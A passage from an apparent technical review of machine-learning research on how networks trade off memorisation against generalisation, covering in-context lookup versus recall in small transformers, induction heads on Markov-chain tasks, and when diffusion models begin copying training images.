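probability of label +1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−(memory score + lookup score)))

The lookup circuit compares the last item with each item in the sequence and pays more attention to those that are more similar. The share of its attention that goes to the matching item is approximately

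e^β / (e^β + N − 1)

With 100 items, the right item gets 1% of the attention when β = 0, 60% when β = 5 and 99.6% when β = 10. The circuit then averages the labels, weighted by attention, and multiplies the result by w. Lookup works only if β is large enough to concentrate attention on the right item and w is large enough for that item's label to determine the answer.

Early in training, gradient descent changes the two numbers at approximately these rates:

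rate of change of w = (c/N) × e^β

rate of change of β = (c/N) × w × e^β

Here c is the average probability that the memorising circuit, on its own, gives to the wrong label. It starts at one half and falls towards zero as the circuit memorises the items. The two circuits share no weights and affect each other only through the remaining loss. Both rates are proportional to c, so memorising slows down lookup.

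At first the competition is one-sided, because the lookup circuit's output is so small that it barely affects how fast the other circuit memorises. Once the network has learned lookup, the gradient reaching the memorising circuit is multiplied by about e^(−w). At w = 5, this makes memorising about 150 times slower.

The equations also explain why lookup appears suddenly. A larger w makes β grow faster, and a larger β makes both w and β grow faster. Progress is therefore very slow at first and then accelerates sharply. It starts because of chance differences between the numbers of +1 and −1 labels in a sequence. If +1 is more common, the last item is slightly more likely to have that label, because it is a copy of one of the others. The network can lower its loss a little by following the majority, which makes w positive.

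### From learning times to a threshold

Nguyen and Reddy first calculated how long lookup takes to develop when there are too many items to memorise, so that c stays at one half. Suppose w starts at zero and β at a small value β₀. Dividing the first rate by the second and integrating gives w = √(2(β − β₀)). Substituting this into the second rate and integrating again until β is large gives

lookup time ≈ N × √(2π) × e^(−β₀)

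The units depend on the learning rate. Lookup time is proportional to sequence length, because in a longer sequence the matching item initially receives a smaller share of the attention. It also depends exponentially on the random starting value β₀, so a network that starts at −0.2 takes about 50% longer than one that starts at 0.2.

When the network can memorise, lookup develops more slowly as c falls. Nguyen and Reddy account for this with an effective time, which adds up the progress that lookup could have made by step t:

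I_K(t) = 2 × ∫ c dt′, from 0 to t

While c is one half, effective time passes at the same rate as training time. When the memorising circuit gives the wrong label a probability of only 0.1, effective time passes at a fifth of that rate. If c falls quickly enough, effective time never exceeds a final value, I_K(∞), however long training continues. Nguyen and Reddy treat this value as the memorisation time for K items. The network learns lookup if

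lookup time < I_K(∞)

No existing theory told them how I_K(∞) depends on the number of items, so they measured it. They trained the MLP alone to memorise sets of 500 to 50,000 items and found

I_K(∞) ∝ K^ν, with ν ≈ 0.7

Doubling the number of items therefore multiplies memorisation time by about 1.6, and ten times as many items take about five times as long.

The threshold K* is the number of items at which the two times are equal. Lookup time is proportional to N, and memorisation time to K^0.7, so

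K* ∝ N^(1/ν) ≈ N^1.43

If the sequences become twice as long, lookup takes twice as long to develop. The number of items then has to increase by a factor of about 2.7 before memorising is slow enough for lookup to develop first. If the threshold is 10,000 items at N = 100, the theory predicts a threshold of about 27,000 at N = 200.

This threshold is far below any likely storage limit. Ten thousand labels with two possible values contain 10,000 bits, and the MLP has roughly 300,000 weights or more. Storing all the labels therefore takes about 0.03 bits per weight, a small fraction of the 0.785 that Song and Ye measured. This low load may be why memorisation time grows only as a power of K here, whereas it grew exponentially in Song and Ye's networks, which were closer to capacity.

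### Testing the predictions

The simplified model reproduces the main behaviour, but Nguyen and Reddy did not derive it from the transformer. They therefore tested its predictions on the original one-layer transformer.

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The threshold grows as N^1.43 | The measured exponent was about 1.41 |
| When memorising is impossible, the median lookup time is proportional to N | It was, in about 100 runs per sequence length |
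| Lookup times have a long tail, because of the random starting weights | Some runs took far longer than the median |
| Near the threshold, a run learns lookup fairly early or never | Most of about 250 runs did one or the other |
| Lookup is harder to learn if every sequence has equal numbers of each label | Many more runs failed, and the threshold rose greatly |
| After lookup appears, the loss on lookup tests determines the loss on recall tests | The two losses closely followed the predicted curve |

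The most informative result is the exponent, 0.7, which Nguyen and Reddy obtained by training an MLP on its own, without any sequences. It correctly predicted how the transformer's threshold would depend on sequence length. The capacity account implies that the threshold should stay the same, because longer sequences do not add items to memorise or reduce the MLP's storage.

The results near the threshold support the same conclusion. With 9,666 items, networks of the same size, and therefore the same capacity, either learned lookup or failed to, depending on their random starting weights and training order. In the theory, a network can learn lookup only while the memorising circuit still leaves enough errors to learn from. A network that starts slightly too slowly misses this period and never learns lookup, which explains why there were few late successes. The exponential effect of β₀ makes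 the difference larger, since reducing β₀ by 0.1 raises the predicted threshold by about 15%.

Balancing the labels removes the small majority effect that normally makes w positive. The two circuits can still store and compute as much as before, but the signal that usually starts lookup learning is gone. Some runs with balanced labels stopped at intermediate solutions that did not appear in normal training.

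The last prediction tests whether the two circuits add their scores. Suppose a network has learned lookup and then receives a familiar item with no match in the sequence. Its attention goes to the most similar item, whose label is right only half the time. The stronger the lookup circuit, the more confident its wrong answers are. According to the formula, a network with a loss of 0.01 on lookup tests should have a loss of about 2.3 on recall tests, much worse than the 0.69 from guessing. The measured losses agree with the formula, which supports the additive model, at least after lookup has appeared.

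The other results, on the median time and its long tail, support the account of how lookup develops. They provide little evidence about what sets the threshold, because Nguyen and Reddy replaced the items at every step, which left nothing to memorise. Nguyen and Reddy also found that lookup time was proportional to N in a two-layer transformer.

### When capacity would set the threshold

The theory also covers an MLP with too little capacity to finish memorising. Here, c does not fall fast enough to stop effective time from increasing without limit. Effective time eventually exceeds any lookup time, so the network always learns lookup, however slowly. Nguyen and Reddy call this case capacity-constrained. In their measurements, effective time appeared to level off for every set of up to 50,000 items, so they conclude that their MLP was not capacity-constrained.

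A network can meet this criterion even with plenty of free storage, if some items are too rare for it to learn. Suppose item frequencies follow Zipf's law, with the item of rank r appearing in proportion to 1/r^α. Nguyen and Reddy argue that when α is 1 or less, most of the loss comes from the many rare items the network has not memorised. Effective time then keeps growing because of the data, even if the network could store every item, so "capacity-constrained" is a slightly misleading name for this case.

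They cite Chan and colleagues as evidence that such skewed data favour lookup, but Chan and colleagues' results are more mixed. With 12,800 characters, lookup was strongest when all the characters were equally common, and it weakened as the skew increased. Moderate skew, with an exponent of about 1, had the benefit that the same network could recall the ten most common characters and use lookup for new ones. That exponent is typical of word frequencies in natural languages. No network memorised the rare characters at any level of skew. This fits the idea that rare items leave enough loss for lookup to develop, but more skew did not make lookup stronger.

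The criterion is also difficult to apply from a finite experiment, because an MLP that memorises extremely slowly may look as if it will never finish, and one that will never finish may look merely slow. Nguyen and Reddy's conclusion is fairly safe near their main threshold, because they found that the MLP could memorise 10,000 items almost perfectly, but it relies more on extrapolation for the largest sets.

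They do not claim that learning speed explains every such threshold, and they acknowledge that there may be other settings where "capacity constraints play a role". Gibson and colleagues later found a second threshold, set by capacity, in a related network.

### How a network can lose lookup

A network that learns lookup first may later lose it. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) repeated the handwritten-character experiments for up to 50 million steps, whereas the original runs had stopped after 500,000. In the longer runs, lookup peaked and then gradually disappeared, while recall slowly improved. The training loss kept falling, so the loss curve did not reveal that the network was losing a more general ability.

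Nguyen and Reddy's theory offers one explanation. After the network has learned lookup, the memorising circuit goes on improving very slowly. Without weight decay, this does no harm, because w continues to increase. With a penalty of strength λ on w, the strength of lookup settles at the value for which

w × e^w = m/λ

where m measures how much loss the memorising circuit would leave on its own. It starts at about 1 and falls as the circuit memorises more.

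| m, with λ = 0.001 | Strength of lookup, w |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.6 |

As the stored labels become more reliable, lookup reduces the loss less, until that reduction no longer outweighs the weight decay penalty on lookup's weights. Nguyen and Reddy's transformer lost lookup in this way when they applied stronger weight decay to the attention layer than to the MLP. Stronger weight decay on the attention layer made lookup disappear sooner, and in some runs it prevented the network from learning lookup at all.

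In this model, learning speed determines whether lookup appears, and the penalty then determines whether it lasts. The final change is from the general solution to the memorised one, the reverse of grokking, because the penalty falls mainly on the general solution.

Singh and colleagues' larger, 12-layer networks do not fit this explanation well. They lost lookup without any weight decay, although the theory requires some penalty. Applying weight decay to the whole network reduced the loss of lookup and could prevent it throughout training, which suggests that lookup was the solution with smaller weights. Weight decay on the attention layers alone did not prevent the loss of lookup. Applying it to the MLP layers or the image-processing network made the loss less severe, probably because it increased the penalty for storing labels.

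Nguyen and Reddy point out that a single weight-decay setting can affect several circuits at once in a large network, which makes its effects hard to interpret. This could explain why general weight decay protected lookup in one experiment and uneven weight decay destroyed it in another, but it cannot explain a loss of lookup that occurs without weight decay.

Singh and colleagues suggest that recall eventually became the more accurate solution. Attention always spreads a little weight over the wrong items, so predictions made by lookup may never be as confident as those made by recalling a stored label. They also found that wider networks lost lookup more slowly. When they trained networks on data that allowed only one of the two solutions, extra width helped recall but did not consistently help lookup. They infer that width reduced the competition between the two circuits for shared space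 in the network. This would be a kind of capacity limit, but on the room for both solutions to operate together. Nguyen and Reddy's model has no such limit.

### Are the two circuits really independent?

The additive model assumes that each circuit can develop without using any part of the other. This is only approximately true of Nguyen and Reddy's transformer, because the attention layer's output passes through the MLP before it becomes an answer. In networks with more layers, the assumption can fail completely.

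Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, examined a two-layer, attention-only transformer. Its input was two labelled characters followed by a third to classify. As before, lookup appeared and then faded, but this time the solution that replaced it combined recall with copying. The network used its stored knowledge to select which of the two labels in the sequence belonged to the last character, then copied that label. If the correct label was missing from the sequence, the network did little better than chance.

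This hybrid solution shared much of its mechanism with lookup. In both, the second layer found the relevant label and copied it to the output. The first layer differed, as its attention moved from the preceding position in the sequence to the current one. To check this, Singh and colleagues combined the second layer from the end of training with first layers from earlier stages. Except at the very beginning of training, each combined network behaved almost exactly like the original network at the same stage.

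Sharing a layer can help lookup develop. When Singh and colleagues reshuffled the labels for every sequence, only lookup could solve the task, and a new network learned very slowly. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished ordinary training and kept that layer fixed. Lookup therefore appeared sooner when the network could also learn the competing strategy. Nguyen and Reddy's equations cannot produce this result, because in them progress on memorising can only slow lookup down.

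Singh and colleagues trained another network on data that allowed only the hybrid solution, then switched it to data that allowed both. Lookup appeared for a while if they switched early, but never appeared if they waited until the hybrid solution had fully formed. This result supports the learning-speed account, even though the two solutions are not independent.

Lookup may be more stable in Nguyen and Reddy's experiments because the matching items in their task are always exact copies. Singh and colleagues normally used two different drawings of the same character, so the network had to recognise that they matched. When they made the matching drawing an exact copy, lookup persisted. Exact copies would make lookup as accurate as recall in the long run, so a penalty would be necessary to remove it, as Nguyen and Reddy's theory predicts.

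*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (2024) also keeps the two solutions separate, but its network learns a gate that chooses between them for each input. Recall takes over where the network has seen enough examples to predict accurately, and lookup develops where examples are scarce, if the data are diverse enough. With more training, recall becomes reliable for more inputs and the gate moves away from lookup. This model therefore also loses lookup late in training, but the cause is the relative accuracy of the two solutions, not a penalty on the weights.

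Nguyen and Reddy acknowledge that their evidence comes from small networks and an artificial task. Their items are random and have only two possible labels, so a network can learn lookup by adjusting little more than two numbers. The derivation also assumes that different items are almost unrelated and that each sequence contains a single match. With only 63 numbers per item, chance similarities would make this approximation inaccurate in very long sequences. A large language model probably contains many overlapping circuits, and in natural text it is often unclear whether an answer comes from memory or from the context. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* reports that training real language models to memorise more information can override their in-context learning. This is evidence that the two solutions compete in larger models, but it does not show that their relative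 learning speeds decide the outcome.

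## Changing the speed of one circuit: two thresholds in one network

Nguyen and Reddy changed how fast lookup develops by altering the data, for example by using longer sequences. Gibson and colleagues ran the most direct test of the learning-speed account so far by changing the speed of one circuit itself. In the same network, they also found signs of a second threshold, which seems to depend on capacity.

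### Four ways to predict the next state

The task uses Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and a table of 100 transition probabilities, such as the probability that state 7 follows state 3. The ten probabilities for what follows a given state add up to one, so only 90 of the 100 can vary freely. Gibson and colleagues drew K random chains before training and generated each training sequence from one of them. The network had to predict every next state in a sequence of up to 256 states.

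The sequences were new at every step, so memorising them would not have helped, but the network could memorise the K chains. It generalises if it also predicts sequences from chains outside the training set.

*Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning* (Park, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) introduced this task and found that transformers solve it in four ways.

| Strategy | What it takes from the sequence | How it predicts the next state | Depends on stored chains |
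|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency counting | How often each state occurs | Favours the most common states | No |
| Transition counting | Which state follows which | Favours the states that followed the current one earlier | No |
| Frequency-based recall | How often each state occurs | Works out which stored chain is likely, then uses its probabilities | Yes |
| Transition-based recall | Which state follows which | Works out which stored chain is likely, then uses its probabilities | Yes |

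Transition counting is the best strategy for new chains. It estimates the probability that state b follows state a as

(number of times b followed a + 1) / (number of times a occurred + 10)

If state 3 has occurred 20 times and state 7 came next on 8 of those occasions, the estimate is 9/30, or 30%.

Recall needs much less evidence because it only has to identify one chain from a known set. If one stored chain gives every observed transition twice the probability that another does, it is about 1,000 times more likely to be the source after ten transitions. With 128 chains, transition-based recall nearly reaches its best performance after about 100 states, whereas transition counting needs about 10,000 to do nearly as well. Ideal recall therefore always has the lower training loss, so it is unclear why a network would learn to count transitions at all.

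Park and colleagues used two tests to tell the strategies apart. They shuffled the states in a sequence, which destroys the transitions but keeps the frequencies, and they checked whether the network's predictions were closer to its training chains than to new random ones. Networks trained on few chains ended up using recall, while those trained on many counted transitions. Networks trained on an intermediate number learned to count transitions but slowly returned to recall.

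A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before transition counting appeared. Park and colleagues see no reason why a wider network couldn't count transitions, so they infer that recall develops faster in wider networks. But wider networks can also store more chains, so the result fits the capacity account equally well.

### Tracing the circuits

To change the speed of one circuit, Gibson and colleagues first had to find which parts of the network belonged to it. Their transformer has two layers, each an attention layer followed by an MLP. They mapped 23 connections between the parts. For each connection, they replaced the signal it carried with that signal's average over 512 sequences, then measured how much the network's predictions changed. The connections that mattered most formed a candidate circuit. The researchers tested each candidate by disabling every connection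 outside it at once, then by adding or removing single connections.

Transition counting relies on an induction head, a circuit made of two attention layers. The first layer attends to the previous state, so every position stores its own state and the one before it. The second attends to positions where the stored previous state matches the current state. For example, if the current state is 3, it gathers all the states that came right after a 3.

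Transition-based recall uses a different circuit, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. The first attention layer again pairs each state with the previous one, and the first MLP turns each pair into a list of numbers, λ. The second attention layer then averages these lists over the whole sequence:

task vector = average of λ(previous state, state)

The task vector identifies the chain. The second MLP acts as a decoder, combining the task vector with the current state to produce the probabilities for the next state. To check this, Gibson and colleagues took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it into the network while it was processing a sequence from another chain. The network's predictions then matched the chain the inserted vector came from.

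The tracing worked best in a network trained on 32 chains. With 64 or 128 chains, the traced recall circuit did not reproduce the full network's predictions well on its own, although swapping task vectors still had the same effect. The circuit is therefore less well understood near the first threshold, which lies between 64 and 128 chains.

### The first threshold

Early in training, the network counts frequencies, however many chains there are. With few chains, it then moves on to frequency-based recall and gradually to transition-based recall. Above a threshold of about 94 chains, which Gibson and colleagues call K₁*, it suddenly develops an induction head instead. They located the threshold by measuring how strongly the second attention layer behaved like an induction head at any point in training.

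Gibson and colleagues attribute the threshold to a race between circuits. More chains take longer to memorise, but above K₁* the induction head always appears after about the same number of steps. They illustrate the competition with a simple model in which the network mixes the predictions of two circuits, a and b:

prediction = g × (prediction of a) + (1 − g) × (prediction of b)

Training raises g when circuit a gives the correct state a higher probability than circuit b does. The gradient reaching circuit a is multiplied by g, and the gradient reaching circuit b by 1 − g. At g = 0.9, circuit a's gradient is weighted nine times as heavily as circuit b's. A small early lead can therefore grow until the other circuit hardly learns, even if that circuit would have been better in the end.

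The results near the threshold are consistent with this account. Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks on the same task with 94 chains, varying only the random seed. Each network either developed an induction head early or still had none after 50,000 steps. Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer model shows the same pattern.

### Slowing the generalising circuit

Gibson and colleagues then slowed the induction head by reducing the gradient through the first layer's attention to the previous state. They split each of these attention values, A, into two parts:

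A = wA + (1 − w)A

The network uses both parts when it makes a prediction, so the total is still A. But the training program treats the second part as a constant when it calculates gradients. With w = 0.1, the gradient through this attention is a tenth of its usual size.

This roughly doubled K₁*, even though the network's storage capacity was unchanged, so capacity alone cannot set the threshold. Gibson and colleagues trained the slower networks ten times as long, so those networks did not simply run out of training time.

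They also checked, using plain stochastic gradient descent (a simpler update rule than their standard one), that the intervention affected the right circuit. It delayed transition counting when there were many chains, and did not affect how fast networks learned frequency-based recall when there were few. Transition-based recall also needs attention to the previous state, so the intervention may have slowed it too. But near K₁* the induction head competes mainly with frequency-based recall, which does not use this attention. Any slowing of transition-based recall would have worked against the observed shift.

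The experiment also rules out a simpler explanation, that the network switches to whichever strategy predicts better. Frequency-based recall does get worse as the number of chains grows, because state frequencies alone no longer identify the right chain, and its training loss eventually exceeds that of transition counting. But changing the gradient does not change how well either strategy predicts, so a difference in accuracy cannot explain why the threshold moved.

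A rough calculation also suggests that the network had enough capacity to memorise 94 chains. Gibson and colleagues' architecture has about 91,000 weights, and 94 chains contain 8,460 free probabilities, so there are almost 11 weights for each probability. Even at Song and Ye's low rate of 0.785 bits per weight, the network could store each probability with more than 8 bits. More direct evidence is that networks trained on somewhat more than 94 chains first learn to count transitions and later memorise the chains, so they must have had enough capacity to do so.

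### Speeding up memorising

In a second experiment, Gibson and colleagues made memorising faster. They gave each chain its own learned list of 64 numbers and added the correct chain's list to the input of the second MLP, so the network no longer had to work out which chain had produced the sequence. This raised K₁* about tenfold, to roughly 900 chains. Frequency-based recall now developed sooner when there were few chains, but transition counting still took as long as before when there were many.

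The direction of the change supports the learning-speed account, but its size is harder to interpret because the extra signal changes more than speed. It removes half of the memorising task, so the network only has to store each chain's probabilities. Recall also becomes more accurate because the signal identifies the right chain from the first state of the sequence. The added lists also give the network about 58,000 new weights for 900 chains. A defender of the capacity account could argue that the network had more room for the chains or needed less room to store them.

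None of these objections applies to the experiment that slowed the induction head, so it is the better evidence even though it produced a smaller shift. Together, the two results show that changing the learning speed of either of the competing circuits moves the threshold, although the simple mixing model does not predict how far the threshold should move in either case.

### A second threshold

Above K₁*, counting transitions comes first but does not necessarily last. The training loss can still fall below the level that transition counting achieves, and only memorising can bring it there. Gibson and colleagues measured the delay between the appearance of the induction head and the moment when the training loss passed this level. The delay grew with the number of chains approximately as

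delay ∝ 1 / (K₂* − K)²

with K₂* at about 7,000. According to this formula, the delay is four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, and 36 times as long with 6,000. At 7,000 it becomes infinite, so the network would never switch to memorising.

They made a separate estimate by counting the chains each network had memorised. A chain counted as memorised if the network's loss on its sequences was at least 0.001 lower than that of transition counting. They chose this margin because networks trained with an unlimited supply of chains, which had nothing to memorise, varied by about that much. Beyond about 256 chains, the networks memorised only some of them, even when the researchers projected the trend to the end of training. The share memorised kept falling as they added chains, and a straight line through the results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains.

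| Number of chains | What the network learns first, after counting frequencies | What happens with more training |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Frequency-based recall | It moves gradually to transition-based recall |
| From about 94 to about 7,000 | Transition counting | It returns to memorising, after a delay that grows with the number of chains |
| Above about 7,000 | Transition counting | It keeps counting transitions, if the extrapolation is right |

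In the middle range, a network generalises only temporarily. Its loss on new chains drops sharply when the induction head forms, then rises again as memorising takes over. Similarly, image generators can produce new images before they start to reproduce their training data.

Gibson and colleagues argue that K₂* reflects a limit on capacity. A set of 7,000 chains has 630,000 free probabilities, or about seven for every weight in the network. Even at 3.95 bits per weight, the highest rate in the earlier measurements of language models, the network would have less than 0.6 bits for each probability, which is too little to store all the chains accurately.

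But a limit on total storage does not fully explain the results. A network with limited storage could still memorise a few hundred of the 7,000 chains, which would lower its loss slightly. The share of memorised chains would shrink as the number of chains grew, but it would not reach zero. Gibson and colleagues suggest that the network can no longer reliably encode and retrieve any of the chains. Alternatively, each chain may become so rare in training that the gain from storing it falls below their margin of 0.001.

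### Where the bottleneck lies

To find out what limits memorising, Gibson and colleagues built a reduced model with only the recall circuit. It receives neighbouring pairs of states directly, averages their encodings into a task vector and decodes the result. The model cannot form an induction head. They measured how many chains it could learn before its training loss was no better than that of transition counting.

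| Change to the reduced model | Effect on its threshold |
|---|---|
| Wider task vector | Rose roughly exponentially with width, up to a width of about 100 |
| Second hidden layer in the decoder | Rose from about 100 chains to between 1,000 and 10,000 |
| Second hidden layer in the encoder, which processes the pairs | Almost no change |

Turning a task vector into the right probabilities therefore seems to be harder than encoding the pairs of states. This is good evidence that K₂* depends on the network's structure, but it does not completely separate capacity from speed. Each run of the reduced model lasted at most 400,000 steps, so its threshold measures effective capacity. A deeper decoder may store more chains, learn them faster, or do both.

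The reduced model also generalises when there are very many chains and the task vector is at least about 100 numbers wide, which is enough to hold the sequence's whole table of transitions. Its predictions on new chains then approach those of transition counting. With few chains, the model memorises even when the vector is wide enough. With many chains and too narrow a vector, it neither memorises nor generalises well. More chains than a circuit can store may therefore push it towards the rule, as the capacity account predicts, but only if the circuit can compute the rule.

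### How secure is the second threshold?

Unlike K₁*, which was measured, K₂* is an extrapolation. The two estimates of K₂* agree fairly well, but both extend trends from the same kind of network, and the estimate of 5,000 depends on what counts as a memorised chain. It is also hard to distinguish a delay that becomes infinite at 7,000 chains from one that only becomes extremely long. Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold is hard to detect, because the loss keeps falling slowly and the network might still memorise if trained for long enough.

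There is a theoretical reason to expect memorising to win eventually unless something limits the network. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, analysed a simpler task in which the states in each sequence are independent draws, so only their frequencies matter. Each sequence comes from one of D hidden distributions over V possible symbols. They calculated how much data an ideal learner needs before it can exploit the particular distributions in its training set. Its remaining excess loss is about

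DV / (2 × number of training symbols)

To memorise, the learner has to estimate about DV probabilities, so it needs many more than DV symbols. The generalising solution needs an amount of data that does not depend on D. With enough distributions, the learner therefore generalises first, and it continues to do so over a range of data amounts that widens in proportion to D. The small transformers that Cagnetta and Christensen trained followed both predictions.

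In this theory, the range always ends as the data grow, unless the network has too few parameters or too little training, so a permanent K₂* would require a limit on the network itself. A shortage of data is unlikely to explain K₂* in Gibson and colleagues' experiment. If a similar count applies to Markov chains, 7,000 chains have 630,000 probabilities to estimate, and the network trains on that many transitions in about 20 steps.

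Cagnetta and Christensen also object to calling the late solution "memorising", because it stores the distributions that generated the training sequences, not the sequences themselves. It works on any new sequence from one of those distributions, which is a kind of generalisation. The same is true of the stored Markov chains. If a chain counts as one training example, "memorising" is a reasonable term, but it means something different from storing an image's random label.

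All these results come from small networks and artificial data. Gibson and colleagues found the same four strategies when they varied the architecture and the data in other ways, except in a one-layer network, which could not use transitions. They did not repeat the speed experiments on large language models, where circuits are harder to isolate.

### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, predict similar behaviour without looking inside the network. They question whether limited capacity can fully explain generalisation, since a network that cannot memorise its tasks could learn many imperfect solutions instead of the true rule. They argue that it learns the true rule because that rule is simple and still predicts well.

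They describe a network's predictions as a weighted average of a memorising strategy and a generalising one. The weights depend on the number of training steps N:

log odds of memorising = γN^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔC

ΔL is how much lower the training loss is with memorising than with generalising, and ΔC is how much more complex memorising is. The complexity of each strategy was estimated by compressing a program that carries it out, together with any data it needs. The memorising program has to include every training task, so ΔC grows with the number of tasks. The constants α and γ control how quickly evidence from training builds up, and β controls how strongly complexity counts inside ΔC.

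Early in training, N is small and complexity matters most, so the network generalises if there are enough tasks. As N grows, the lower loss of memorising matters more, and eventually the network memorises. The order is the opposite in the solution-cost account of grokking, where the cost of a solution determines what the network does at the end of training.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on linear regression, on a classification task like Nguyen and Reddy's, and on a task with independent draws like the one Cagnetta and Christensen later analysed. They fitted the three constants to 80% of the combinations of training time and number of tasks, then used the formula to predict the network's behaviour in the rest. The predictions were very accurate. In the regression experiments, for example, the formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variation in the network's predictions.

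Setting the log odds to zero gives the time at which memorising takes over:

N* = (ΔC / (γΔL))^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the extra complexity would quadruple this time. The measured time did grow faster than the number of tasks, although the last two switches they observed came later than predicted. They also found that networks trained on many tasks kept drifting slowly towards memorising. They take this as evidence against Raventós and colleagues' claim that, above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to the generalising method.

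### Do the two explanations compete?

The two explanations mostly address different questions. Wurgaft and colleagues predict which strategy a network will use, but say they do not explain how gradient descent produces the trade-off. Gibson and colleagues identify the circuits and show what happens when one of them learns more slowly. Gautam Reddy co-wrote both papers.

Slowing the induction head's gradients moves the threshold, although it does not change the loss or the complexity of either strategy. The formula would not have predicted this. Wurgaft and colleagues could accommodate it by fitting new constants, since they say that the constants depend on how the network learns. The formula also gives one set of odds for each combination of training time and number of tasks, so it does not explain why networks with 94 chains either develop an induction head early or fail to develop one,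 depending on the random seed.

Capacity enters the formula only indirectly. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the MLP, the networks memorised more and the fitted value of β fell. They interpret the drop in β as a sign that larger networks have a weaker bias towards simple solutions. The drop could equally mean that larger networks have more room for the tasks or learn them faster.

The explanations differ most clearly on what happens above K₂*. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, a network switches to memorising after a finite time whenever memorising has a lower loss, and never switches only if that advantage disappears. For ideal predictors on the Markov chain task, Gibson and colleagues found that the advantage of transition-based recall over transition counting stayed fairly stable as they added chains. Under the formula, the delay with 7,000 chains should therefore be very long but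 finite. If a network trained on 10,000 chains eventually memorised some of them, K₂* would reflect learning speed. A capacity limit would be better supported if larger networks memorised those chains while smaller ones never did, however long they trained.

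## Image generators: early generalisation and later memorisation

In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, transformers trained on a moderate number of Markov chains generalised first and memorised later. Diffusion models, the networks used in image generators such as Stable Diffusion, also generalise before they memorise.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the program adds a random amount of noise to an image, and the network learns to predict that noise. Subtracting the prediction gives an estimate of the clean image. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little at a time.

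### Why the exact optimum copies

Many clean images could lie behind the same noisy one. The loss is a squared error, so the best estimate is an average of the possible originals, weighted by how likely each one is. During training, the only possible originals are the training images. For a noisy image x, the estimate that minimises the training loss is therefore

estimate = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²)

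Here xᵢ is the i-th training image, σ is the noise strength, and ‖x − xᵢ‖ is the distance between x and xᵢ across all their pixels. Suppose two training images lie at squared distances of 100 and 120 from x. With strong noise (σ = 10), they get weights of 52% and 48%, so the estimate is a blend of both. With weak noise (σ = 1), the nearer image gets about 22,000 times as much weight as the other. As the program removes noise, the estimate therefore settles on a single training image, and the program produces a copy of it.

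A model that generates new images therefore cannot have reached this optimum. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, sort the published explanations into three groups. The network may be too small for its data, the training procedure may not reach the optimum, or the architecture may favour other solutions.

### The capacity reading

Early work focused on network size. In *Diffusion Probabilistic Models Generalize when They Fail to Memorize*, Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2023) concluded that a diffusion model can generalise or memorise, but not both.

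In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) measured the largest training set for which at least 90% of a model's generated images were copies. They counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. The limit was about 1,000 CIFAR10 images for a standard network and about 5,000 for one two and a half times as wide. A model trained on all 50,000 images produced no copies, and Gu and colleagues suggested that it lacked the capacity to memorise the whole set.

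A rough calculation makes this plausible. The model had about 56 million parameters, which could hold about 200 million bits at 3.6 bits each. That is about 4,000 bits per image, a sixth of the size of an uncompressed CIFAR10 image. But a recognisable copy may need far fewer bits than an exact one.

Another of their experiments suggests that the network had room for many more images. They gave each of the 50,000 images its own label, unrelated to the image's content, as an extra input to the network. After up to 12,000 passes through the data, more than 65% of the generated images were copies, while a network without labels still produced none. The labels added some weights and probably made memorising easier, because the network no longer had to infer from the noisy picture which image it came from. Even so, a network of roughly the same size could evidently store recognisable versions of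 a large part of the data.

Gu and colleagues also found that longer training increased copying. Their measure is therefore an effective capacity.

### Two times in one training run

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, tracked when networks begin to copy their training images. They trained networks on sets of 128 to 32,768 photographs of celebrities' faces, reduced to 32 × 32 greyscale pixels. The main network had 4 million parameters.

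At regular intervals, they generated 10,000 images and measured their quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares statistics of the generated images with those of real ones and is lower when they are more alike. To detect copies, they used the same one-third rule as Gu and colleagues. Changing the cut-off to a half or a quarter did not affect how their results scaled.

Image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. Copies appeared later, at a time proportional to the number of training images n:

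generalisation time ≈ 100,000 steps

memorisation time ≈ 300 × n steps

With 1,024 images, Bonnaire and colleagues found no copies among the generated images at 190,000 steps, but 47% were copies at 1.62 million steps. The network generates good images without copying during a window between these two times.

| Training images | Good images from | Copies from | Length of safe window |
|---|---|---|---|
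| 1,000 | 100,000 steps | 300,000 steps | 200,000 steps |
| 10,000 | 100,000 steps | 3 million steps | 2.9 million steps |
| 100,000 | 100,000 steps | 30 million steps | 29.9 million steps |

With ten times as much training data, copying takes ten times as long to begin, while image quality levels off at the same time as before. The safe window between these two points therefore becomes roughly ten times as long, and somewhat more than that for small training sets. The last row extends this rule beyond the sizes tested. With fewer than about 330 images there is no safe window, because copying begins before image quality has levelled off.

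The researchers also varied the network's width, giving it between 260,000 and 16 million parameters. Doubling the width halved both the time to generalise and the time to memorise, so the dataset size at which the two were equal hardly changed, except in the narrowest network. If capacity determined whether there is a safe window between them, wider networks should have needed more data to have one.

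### Why memorising takes longer with more data

Bonnaire and colleagues explain the two times with a random-features model, a network of fixed random units with trained output weights, like the one in the Rules-and-Facts model. They studied it at a single noise level, where gradient descent has an exact solution. The solution separates into independent directions in weight space, each with a number λ that determines how fast the network learns it:

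learning time = p / (d × Δ × λ)

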